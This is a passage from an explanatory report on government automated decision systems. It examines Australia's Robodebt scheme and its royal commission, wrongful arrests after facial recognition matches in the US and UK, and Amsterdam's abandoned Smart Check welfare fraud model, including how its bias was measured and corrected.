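In May 2022 a second Senate inquiry called for a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. *Accountability and justice* (Parliament of Australia, 2022), the inquiry's report, included a section on the government's deliberate withholding of information. Labor won the election that month, and in August the new government appointed Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, to run a royal commission. She obtained more than 958,000 government documents, heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and received 1,099 submissions.

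Documents provided most of the evidence of who had known what. In the summary published with its report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme explained that it quoted emails and briefings at length because "direct evidence of what happened has been so lacking". Ministers and officials testified, but they had reputations to protect, and the events were up to eight years old. The documents showed, for example, that in February 2015 officials had told Scott Morrison, then social services minister, that the plan would need a change in the law. Within two weeks, the proposal for cabinet omitted averaging and the need for legislation.

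Recipients were the main source of evidence about how the scheme affected people. For example, they described how the threat of an order barring them from leaving the country influenced how they responded to a debt. A file can record that threat, but it can't show that the threat led someone to pay money they didn't owe.

The commission's evidence on suicide was much less complete. It knew of at least three deaths that it associated with the scheme and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind", according to BBC's *Robodebt*. Two of the dead were Rhys Cauzzo, 28, and Jarrad Madgwick, 22, whose mothers testified. The commission did not estimate a total. In 2019 the department told the Senate that, over a little more than two years, 2,030 people had died after receiving a compliance letter. Critics widely repeated the figure, but it covered deaths from all causes, and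 among hundreds of thousands of adults, many would have died in that time anyway.

*Distress amplification* (2023), an analysis by the Australian think tank Per Capita, looked at debt notices and distress among unemployed people. It was exploratory, and people who receive debt notices may differ in other ways from those who don't, so it cannot show how much of the distress the notices caused.

Holmes did not need proof of what caused the deaths to criticise the government. Osborne reports in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* that Tudge knew of two deaths possibly related to the scheme and did not review it. Each death may have led to an internal review of that person's case, but neither department examined the method behind the debts. One credible report that a false debt contributed to a suicide is a good reason to check the other debts, even if nobody can prove what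 caused the death.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Departments would have to say on their websites, in plain language, when they automate decisions, give people a clear way to seek a review, and release their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. The *Report* also recommends that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit these systems for fairness and ease of use. That body could have calculated the 76% figure and published it in 2017.

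Other recommendations deal more directly with testimony. The scheme's designers had not consulted any outside welfare organisations, so Holmes wanted departments to consult such organisations before changing the benefits system. She also suggested a standing group through which people on benefits could report their experiences, and a system for publishing significant tribunal decisions. Publishing the decisions would make it harder to correct one case and ignore the rest.

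### Corruption findings and compensation

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The commission at first declined to investigate, but reversed that decision after its inspector criticised how it was made. It began investigating in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison, who had since served as prime minister. Morrison said in his 2026 *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that it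 had also cleared him of misleading cabinet.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on these findings. The investigators had obtained key admissions that criminal courts cannot use, and they judged the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. An inquiry that can compel people to answer questions may uncover more than a trial would, but prosecutors may be unable to use those answers.

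Lawyers for the class action reopened its $112 million settlement because it had not taken account of what the commission uncovered. On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of $548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each. About a third as many people registered as received refunds, so even a scheme that offers money reaches only some of the people harmed. The judge thanked Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, the mothers of Rhys and Jarrad, for their part in the proceedings. SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, whereas officials had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion.

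In September 2026 Parliament passed a law to exempt the compensation payments from tax and benefit income tests. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that claimants should receive them before the end of the year. Caulfield's (2026) *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* reported that the company that financed the class action has appealed over its own share.

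### The law on automated decisions

The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, in full or in principle, in November 2023. This committed it to little on automated decisions, because Holmes had only asked it to "consider" a framework and an auditor, which iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported it would do. It consulted on a framework a year later. In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

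A new tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require organisations, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies when computer programs use personal information to make decisions that significantly affect people. Robodebt's recipients would have learned from such a policy that a computer was involved, but not that it was averaging their income.

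In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney, whose article had helped to prompt the 2018 legal advice, examined whether the reforms could prevent a repeat. He concluded that they protect individual rights better and show some promise, still untested, against systemic harm, but do little about its deeper structural causes. Holmes had made a similar point about politics, blaming politicians of both main parties for misleading the public about the extent of welfare fraud, which was minuscule on the evidence before her.

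## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches

On 9 January 2020, two Detroit police officers arrested Robert Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and daughters, for stealing watches from a shop he had last visited in 2014. Facial recognition software had matched his face to a shoplifter's. KPBS (2020) reported that civil rights experts called him the first American known to have been wrongly arrested because of a false match.

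The software turns a photograph of a face into a numerical code and scores its similarity to the code of each photograph in a database. Some systems report only faces that score above a threshold the operator sets. Others return a ranked list of the most similar faces, however low their scores. Unlike Robodebt's fixed rule, a face search misidentifies only a few people out of millions, and most of them cannot know that software was involved.

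### From the camera to the arrest

The fullest account of the case is the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for Williams by lawyers from the University of Michigan and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group. It gives only Williams's allegations, and the city later settled without admitting liability.

On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola watch shop in two minutes. The cameras filmed his face only from above, in shadow and partly hidden by the cap. Five months later, a detective chose a frame from this footage for a facial recognition search. James Craig, then the police chief, later conceded that the image was blurry. The department had no policy at the time on how good an image had to be for a search.

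The Michigan State Police ran the search. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that the software returned 243 photographs in order of similarity, with an expired driving licence photograph of Williams in ninth place, and that the person running the search judged him the best match. The misidentification therefore resulted from both the algorithm's mistakenly high score for Williams and a person's choice. His current licence photograph was also on file with the state but had not come up as a likely match, which was a reason to doubt the result. The report sent to Detroit was marked in capitals as an investigative lead only and not probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American law requires for an arrest.

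A shop assistant had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to force its employees to appear in court. Donald Bussa, the detective who had taken over the case, instead showed six photographs to a security contractor who had never seen the thief and had only watched the same video. Another detective had told her that there was already a match. She picked Williams while holding a still from the video, with Bussa standing nearby. Her choice added no independent evidence, because she had only repeated the software's comparison by eye.

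Bussa asked for a warrant the same day. He described the search result as a "hit" and did not disclose that the woman who identified Williams had not seen the theft. A sergeant who worked in timekeeping approved the request, and neither the prosecutor nor the magistrate received the video. Nobody had checked where Williams was during the theft. He had been driving home from work outside Detroit.

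In September 2019, a few weeks after the magistrate signed the warrant, the department barred facial recognition in non-violent theft cases. It did not review existing warrants, and officers arrested Williams on the earlier warrant in January 2020. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

*Detroit sued over facial recognition arrest error* (Wray, 2021) reports that the police blamed poor investigative work rather than the technology. Most of the mistakes were human, but Williams had no connection with the theft, and detectives would not have made those mistakes about him if the search had not produced his name.

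### What Williams told Congress

On 13 July 2021 Williams testified before a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee. His written statement, *Testimony of Robert Williams* (2021), describes a night on the concrete floor of an overcrowded cell. While he was away, his elder daughter turned over a family photograph because she could not bear to look at it. He learned the reason for his arrest only by luck, when he held the surveillance picture next to his face and heard an officer say that "the computer must have gotten it wrong."

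Williams repeated the officer's explanation to Congress, but he could not have known about the other names on the list or that someone had chosen among them. He also argued that he would not have been arrested if the technology were not flawed, or if police really used it only as an investigative tool. Even an accurate system will occasionally produce a false match, so his arrest is weak evidence that the technology is flawed. It does show that the Detroit police were not using it only as an investigative tool, at least in 2019.

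He told the subcommittee that federal studies had found these systems misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times more often than white people, but he warned against concluding that better accuracy would solve the problem. He objected to having his daughters' faces in a government database at all, and asked Congress to stop police from using the technology. *The key to coherent biometrics laws*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, reported that all eight witnesses thought facial recognition could help solve crimes but had to become more accurate and less biased first, which is nearly the opposite of his written position. The bill he supported, a moratorium on federal use, died at the end of that Congress.

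### The settlement

Williams's lawsuit achieved more. Detroit agreed to change its rules and to pay him $300,000, a sum White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) sets out the terms, which the court can enforce until June 2028.

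Almost every rule answers something that went wrong in his case:

- Police may not seek a warrant, or make an arrest, on the strength of a match plus a lineup. They need other independent and reliable evidence.
- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that there is an independent basis for suspecting the person. A match alone does not count.
- Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup. An officer who does not know which photograph shows the suspect presents the pictures one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the search.
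- The report on a match must state the flaws in the image and how many other photographs of the same person are in the database, which would have exposed the problem of Williams's two licences.
- Officers may request searches only for violent crimes and first-degree home invasion.

The ban on relying on a match and a lineup together matters most. After Williams's arrest, the department said it had introduced three independent sign-offs for each match, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). In February 2023, Detroit police nonetheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. Extra sign-offs make it more likely that the matched person resembles the suspect, but they don't prevent a witness from picking that person out of a lineup because of the resemblance.

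The agreement also requires the department to report every week how many searches it ran and how many produced no lead. The department had to audit every arrest or warrant that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023, and notify prosecutors if the evidence was inadequate. The audit clause does not require it to tell the people arrested.

### The 2019 tests

The "up to 100 times" in Williams's testimony came from a study that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in December 2019, three weeks before his arrest. Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from police mugshots, visa applications, immigration applications and border crossings. They set a score threshold for each algorithm, compared photographs of different people, and counted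 how often the scores wrongly passed the threshold in each demographic group. For many of the photographs, they had only country of birth as a proxy for race.

Most algorithms produced far more false matches for some groups than for others. In one-to-one comparisons, which check whether two photographs show the same person, Asian and African American faces often produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches as white faces, depending on the algorithm. False matches were also more common for women than for men, usually by a factor of two to five. Missed matches, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, varied much less between groups, generally by a factor below three. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no large gap between Asian and white faces, so the gaps were probably due in part to the training photographs.

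Police searches are a different task because they compare one face with a whole database. In tests of this task, the researchers found that false matches were most common for African American women, but not every algorithm showed this gap, and the fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate. The hundredfold figure was the most extreme result of a test that is more like unlocking a phone than identifying a shoplifter.

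These results are now out of date. In 2018, the best algorithm in NIST's tests failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a database of 12 million people. By 2025, the Japanese company NEC had reduced that rate to about 0.07%. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, most algorithms have shown bias in NIST's testing, but the top-ranked ones now show very low differences between groups. These improvements help a suspect only if the police have bought one of the top-ranked algorithms.

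NIST's 2019 study could not have shown what happened to Williams, however many photographs it included. It used no surveillance video, so it did not test the kind of image that Detroit had used. It also did not cover the people who choose an image, pick a name from the list and arrange a lineup. A better algorithm may even make lineups more dangerous, since the strangers it wrongly returns are likely to look more like the culprit.

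### How a tiny error rate adds up

King (2024), a paid expert for Williams, writes in *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King* that the databases police search often hold millions of photographs. If a police force searches a database of five million, and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every ten million comparisons, it would produce an average of one false match for every two searches. At 10,000 searches a year, that would be 5,000 false matches.

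Suppose also that the culprit is in the database half the time and the software always finds him. The year's searches then also produce 5,000 correct matches, so half of all leads point to an innocent person. If officers arrest one in a hundred of the people wrongly matched, they arrest 50 innocent people a year. If the false-match rate were ten times higher, as it was for some groups in 2019, the searches would produce 50,000 false matches and the same 5,000 correct ones.

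Systems that return a ranked list regardless of the scores are worse in one respect, because every name on the list is wrong if the culprit has no photograph in the database. Detroit must now state this in its reports. Laboratory accuracy figures don't show how often this happens, because it depends on who commits crimes and whose photographs the state holds. The complaint quotes Craig's estimate that the technology used by itself would misidentify people about 96% of the time.

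### Counting the arrests

Police are known to have wrongfully arrested 15 Americans after a false facial recognition match, according to the latest count, in the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (10 June 2026). Earlier that year, the ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler had named 14 in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. The count covers only cases that have become public, and the ACLU represents several of the people on it.

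In January 2025, *The Washington Post* found at least eight wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026. The list of 14 leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, so the number of public cases is probably above 15.

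Far more cases may be hidden. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited, but the ACLU added her case to its list only in 2026. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators, and one of the recipients ran a search and sent back her name. The bank investigator told one county's police that facial recognition had produced the match, but told two others only that someone had "recognized" her, so even the detectives there may not have known where the name came from.

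Defendants seldom find out that police used facial recognition, because police and prosecutors often do not consider themselves obliged to disclose a search. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* pointed out that Robert Williams was unusual in being able to discover that a false match was behind his arrest. The known cases also lean towards people with good alibis. An innocent person who was home alone during the crime and accepted a plea bargain to get out of jail would look like a correct match.

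Nobody knows how many facial recognition searches American police run, so the rate of wrongful arrests per search is unknown. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that New York City police ran about 26,000 searches and skipped a supervisor's check in a third of them. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* covers the wrongful arrest there of Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the man police were looking for. One known wrongful arrest among 26,000 searches might mean that the technology is very safe, or that other victims never learned about the search. A lawsuit accuses police in Reno, Nevada, of thousands of unlawful arrests based on matches, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. That allegation is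 not a count of mistaken identity, because an arrest can be unlawful even when the software has found the right person.

Most of the people in the known cases are Black, which is consistent with the 2019 tests but does not confirm them. Police may search for Black suspects more often, and mugshot databases hold a disproportionate number of Black faces, so an unbiased algorithm could produce the same pattern. Three of the 14 cases are from Detroit, but this does not show that its police were the worst in the country, because Williams's lawsuit led lawyers and reporters there to look for other cases.

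The cases show how false matches led to arrests. In at least seven of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup that police had built around a false match. The ACLU of Maryland found that in most of the known cases, police had been warned that a match is not an identification and arrested the person anyway. Fourteen cases were enough to establish both facts, which tests of the algorithms could not have shown.

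### Britain

British police use live facial recognition much more openly. Cameras on a van scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist of wanted people, and officers stop anyone who sets off an alert. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man whose face South Wales Police had scanned, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to check its software for bias. The force and London's Metropolitan Police then had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, test the software with about 400 volunteers.

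The UK's National Physical Laboratory reported in 2023 that at a face-match threshold of 0.6 or higher, there was no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups or between men and women. At lower thresholds, Black people were more likely to set off a false alert. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, the chance of a false alert at 0.6 was about 1 in 6,000 for each person who walked past.

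Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who tries to keep young people away from knife crime, was one of the people falsely flagged. Officers stopped him outside London Bridge station in February 2024, held him for more than 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints, although he showed them identity documents. He called the technology "stop and search on steroids". Thompson knew at once that facial recognition had misidentified him, which Robert Williams might never have learned about his own case. With the campaign group Big Brother Watch, Thompson challenged the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy in the High Court, which heard the case in January 2026.

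The force also reports that it scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025 and recorded ten false alerts, or roughly one for every 310,000 faces. Eight of the ten were for Black people. That share could reflect bias, but ten cases are very few, and judging it would require knowing the ethnic mix of the crowds and the watchlists.

Police also search the Police National Database, which holds millions of custody photographs, for faces from CCTV and phones. These searches use a different algorithm, in which the NPL found much larger gaps. At one setting, the share of searches that wrongly returned a candidate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The Home Office published these results in December 2025, but police leaders had known about the bias for more than a year. *The Guardian* reported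 that they raised the threshold in 2024 to reduce the bias, which cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56% to 14%, then reversed the decision after forces complained of losing leads. As with Robodebt, officials kept using the system despite having evidence of its errors that outsiders lacked.

The Home Office published the figures on the day it opened a consultation on a legal framework for facial recognition. The consultation asked which uses should need special authorisation and whether a single new regulator should oversee them. The Home Office also said that it had bought a replacement algorithm, which had shown no statistically significant bias in independent tests. The consultation ran until 12 February 2026. In January, the government announced that it would increase the number of live facial recognition vans from ten to fifty, though the replies could still affect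 the conditions on police use.

### Which evidence produced which rules

Williams's case did not prompt the first American bans. San Francisco stopped its police using facial recognition in May 2019, before his arrest and before the NIST study. Boston's council voted for a ban on 24 June 2020, the day his story became national news. Ricardo Arroyo, who sponsored it, said that the technology had "an obvious racial bias", a conclusion from laboratory tests, and that it had a chilling effect on civil liberties.

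| Place | Rule | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco (2019), Boston (2020) | No police use | Earlier tests, fear of surveillance |
| Virginia (2022) | Algorithm must find at least 98% of true matches in NIST's tests | Tests |
| Detroit (2024) | No arrest on a match plus a lineup | Williams's case |
| Indiana | Similar to Detroit's | Probably the known arrests |
| London and South Wales | Threshold for live alerts based on the NPL's results | Bridges's lawsuit, then tests |
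| Police National Database | Replacement algorithm | Tests |

Virginia's law requires a facial recognition algorithm to find 98% of true matches in testing. An algorithm that does so can still return thousands of innocent people, because the 98% covers only searches in which the right person is in the database. A legislature that relies only on tests can overlook this problem. The law also requires differences between demographic groups to be small, and it does not allow a match to establish probable cause, a safeguard that does not depend on the algorithm's accuracy.

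In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Osorio to sue the detective who arrested him. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio alleges in his complaint that the department's own policy treated matches only as leads. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and a detective who adds a lineup to the match could argue that he has corroborated it. Detroit's rule does not allow that argument. A committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill that would limit how matches are used in warrants.

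## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and the place of affected people in impact assessments

Robert Williams could testify to Congress only because the police had already arrested him. An impact assessment is supposed to find a system's faults before they harm anyone, and some governments now encourage officials to consult the people a system will affect during the assessment. Amsterdam did this more thoroughly than most when it built a model to screen welfare applications. An earlier Dutch attempt to find benefit fraud had brought down the national government.

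### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim part of their childcare costs from the tax authority. Over six years the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, mostly migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. A parent who had left out a signature or a small payment could have to repay a year's benefit, which came to tens of thousands of euros for some families.

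Parents' accounts established how severe the harm was. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017 after investigating complaints from a group of families, and in 2019 the Socialist Party published a "black book" of parents' stories. Together, the accounts also revealed how many of the families had a migrant background. But each parent saw only a letter and a debt, and could not see that nationality was an input to the risk model that picked applications for checking. The officials who checked those applications did not learn why the model had picked them either.

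The Dutch Data Protection Authority, which could demand the records, reported in July 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator of risk, and called this discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the parents that December, and the government resigned a month later. The regulator's finding explained which families the model selected but not why the consequences were so harsh, since the repayment rule would have ruined families of any nationality.

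Amnesty International (2023) concluded that it is almost impossible to build welfare fraud models without bias, when Amsterdam had just finished trying to do so.

### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to the investigations department. Investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy.

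In 2019 Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check to take over caseworkers' initial review of cases. The aim was to refer fewer people to investigators and find errors in a larger share of their cases. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, an algorithm that adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information about an applicant, so officials can see how much her assets, for example, added to her score. Smart Check used 15 such features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the developers also tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postal codes. Anyone who scored above 0.56 was flagged for investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's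 entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated and a third decided on the benefit before anyone could lose money.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which the city had labelled as worthwhile or not. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical companion to the investigation, identifies two weaknesses in these data. The labels depended on subjective judgment, as the city admitted, and more than half of the cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data will tend to greatly overestimate how often an investigation is warranted.

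### The objections of welfare recipients

The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare and work. City employees presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after design work started, and met with it twice more. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, said, "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

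In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to a later account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, the council had three reasons. It considered some variables discriminatory, particularly year of birth. It thought processing so much personal data to catch a few irregularities was disproportionate, since by its figures only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

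The city removed age and some other variables, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and continued the project. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved it. Of the bodies the city consulted while building the model, only the one that included welfare recipients told it to stop.

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group and its members feared another scandal. He may have been right that no evidence would have changed their minds. The council was also a selected group, with 15 seats in a city with about 35,000 welfare recipients, and someone who has campaigned on welfare for forty years is probably more suspicious of the city than the average claimant. Nobody surveyed the other recipients,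 so we don't know how many shared the council's view. This makes the council's advice weaker evidence of what recipients in general thought, but it doesn't weaken the argument about year of birth, which the developers could check for themselves.

### Several meanings of bias

In May 2022, two months after the council's advice, the city's analysts ran the model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the people it flagged, who faced no consequences as a result. Privacy law barred the city from sharing the real files, so Lighthouse later obtained the totals by writing tests for the city to run on them. Lighthouse acknowledges that the city could have supplied wrong numbers but saw no sign that it had.

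The table converts the figures for the original model into people per 1,000. About half of the people in these data had something worth investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants.

| Per 1,000 people | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 470 | 597 |
| Flagged by the model | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 40% | 33% |
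| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to find | 26% | 44% |

By most of these measures, the model was biased against people without Dutch nationality. It flagged more of them, wrongly flagged more of them, and was much more likely to flag an honest applicant who was not Dutch than one who was. But by one measure it was biased against Dutch applicants, because a flag on them was more likely to be a mistake.

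No adjustment would have removed every gap. If the city had required stronger signs of trouble before flagging non-Dutch applicants, enough to cut the number wrongly flagged from 177 to 137, the share of their flags that were mistaken would have fallen below 33%, while the Dutch share stayed at 40%. As long as the groups differ in how many people are worth investigating, an imperfect model that closes one gap will open or widen another. The figures of 470 and 597 also depend on what investigators had chosen to count as a problem.

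The city decided to equalise the share of people in each group who were wrongly flagged. It reasoned that the harm is a needless investigation, and that the share of flags that are mistaken is more a measure of the model's efficiency. This choice is defensible, but it involves a judgment about which unfairness matters most, and the Participation Council had stopped taking part before the results came in.

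On the chosen measure, people without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women. Smart Check did not use nationality or sex as inputs, so other features must have acted as proxies for them. Leaving nationality out, which the tax authority had failed to do, was therefore not enough to prevent unequal rates of wrongful flagging.

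The analysts also tested the caseworkers, which governments rarely do before they automate a task. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern from the model and wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals. No single applicant could have discovered this from her own investigation, although according to van der Vliet the council had always said that the existing process was discriminatory.

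### Reweighting the data

The team knew the project would be cancelled if it could not correct the bias, and it turned to a technique called reweighting. This technique gives some training cases more weight and others less, until nationality is no longer linked to past trouble in the data.

Suppose that 470 of 1,000 files from Western applicants and 600 of 1,000 from non-Western applicants were labelled worth investigating, an average of 535. Each of the 470 then gets a weight of 1.14 and each of the 600 a weight of 0.89, so both groups appear to have 535 such files. The remaining files get a weight of 0.88 for Western applicants and 1.16 for non-Western ones. A feature that only indicates where someone comes from then no longer helps the model predict which files are labelled worth investigating, so the model learns to rely on it less.

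On the test data, the model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," de Koning said.

However, the team had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged, as were full-time parents, for whom the gap had grown. Hans de Zwart, a former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who was advising the city, warned that the model might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in particular postal codes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

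The size of the pilot that followed supports his view. It covered nearly 1,600 applications, and dividing them by sex, nationality, parenthood and three age bands gives 24 groups of about 67 people each. If one in ten people were wrongly flagged, a typical group would contain six or seven mistakes, too few to tell discrimination from chance.

### The pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on real applications in the spring and summer of 2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Elected councillors heard about the project only that March. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt they were "being informed" rather than asked, a complaint similar to the Participation Council's about democratic control.

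According to both publications of the joint investigation, Smart Check sent more people to be investigated, though it was meant to send fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at picking applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse points out that the extra flags were predictable from the training data and easy to fix, because the city could have raised the 0.56 threshold. The bias was harder to explain. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others, the reverse of the first test. Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, and after the investigation came out, the city said its own bias analysis had not looked at parenthood.

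The city describes the model more favorably on its research website. It reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures for the first claim, and Lighthouse's totals, which came from the city, suggest the opposite.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and one man in ten was wrongly flagged, an unbiased model would produce a gap between men and women as large as 22%, in either direction, about 15% of the time by chance. If one man in five was wrongly flagged, it would do so only about 3% of the time. A pilot of this size could raise a suspicion of bias but could hardly have ruled it out.

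Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said that he could hardly have defended a pilot that turned out to be heavily biased, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. De Koning and others had wanted about another year to refine the model. City councillors endorsed the decision to stop the following April. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

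Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though its own measurements had shown they were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. It marks the model "out of use" in its Algorithm Register but still claims there that the model judges applications better than a staff member.

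### Two kinds of objection

The pilot could test some of the recipients' objections. They had predicted discrimination, and the tests found it. The recipients had named year of birth, but the tests found problems with nationality, sex and parenthood, and the bias on nationality and sex changed direction between tests. No one inside or outside the council had foreseen this. The pilot could also test the city's promise of fewer needless investigations, and by Lighthouse's figures the model did not reduce them.

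Whether the model was disproportionate is only partly a factual question. The city and the recipients used the word differently. In the city's Algorithm Register, a proportionate system is one that investigates fewer people unnecessarily, which can be counted. The Participation Council meant that officials should not run everyone's personal data through a fraud model to find a few offenders. By the council's 3% figure, the pilot scored 1,600 people to find about 48. An audit can correct that estimate, but it cannot establish how many people's privacy is worth giving up to find the offenders.

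A good reply to the council is that caseworkers already read the same applications with the same suspicion, so an objection to screening applies to them too. Van der Vliet and other advocates accepted this. They thought the city should deal with the cost of living, the duty to document every small change in circumstances, and its distrust of the people it was supposed to help. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

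So the recipients would have had the same objection to a fair and accurate model. De Koning treated a passed bias test as permission to continue, but the test addressed only the objection that could be tested. The municipality responded to the other objection in general terms in October 2023. It wrote that giving up algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable, citing cars that scan number plates to check for unpaid parking (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), although the Participation Council had asked it to give up only the welfare fraud model.

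The city ended the project because of what it measured, 20 months after the recipients had asked it to stop. The measurements led to that decision because the burden of proof was on those who wanted to use the model. According to the city, Groot Wassink stopped because he could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. Caseworkers have never had to meet that standard, and no pilot of 1,600 applications could have met it. He probably set it because he remembered the childcare scandal, in which case the parents' stories influenced his decision more than anything the Participation Council wrote.

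### What the rules require

Smart Check went through a data protection assessment, an AI assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide. Rules on impact assessments differ in what officials must examine, but they require officials to do little for the people affected.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete before using an automated system to help make decisions about people. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels, and the department must publish the result. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review and a human making the final decision. The questionnaire asks whom the department has consulted. Consultation earns points as a precaution, and departments that score well on precautions get a reduction in their risk score. But a department can complete the form without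 having spoken to anyone the system will affect.

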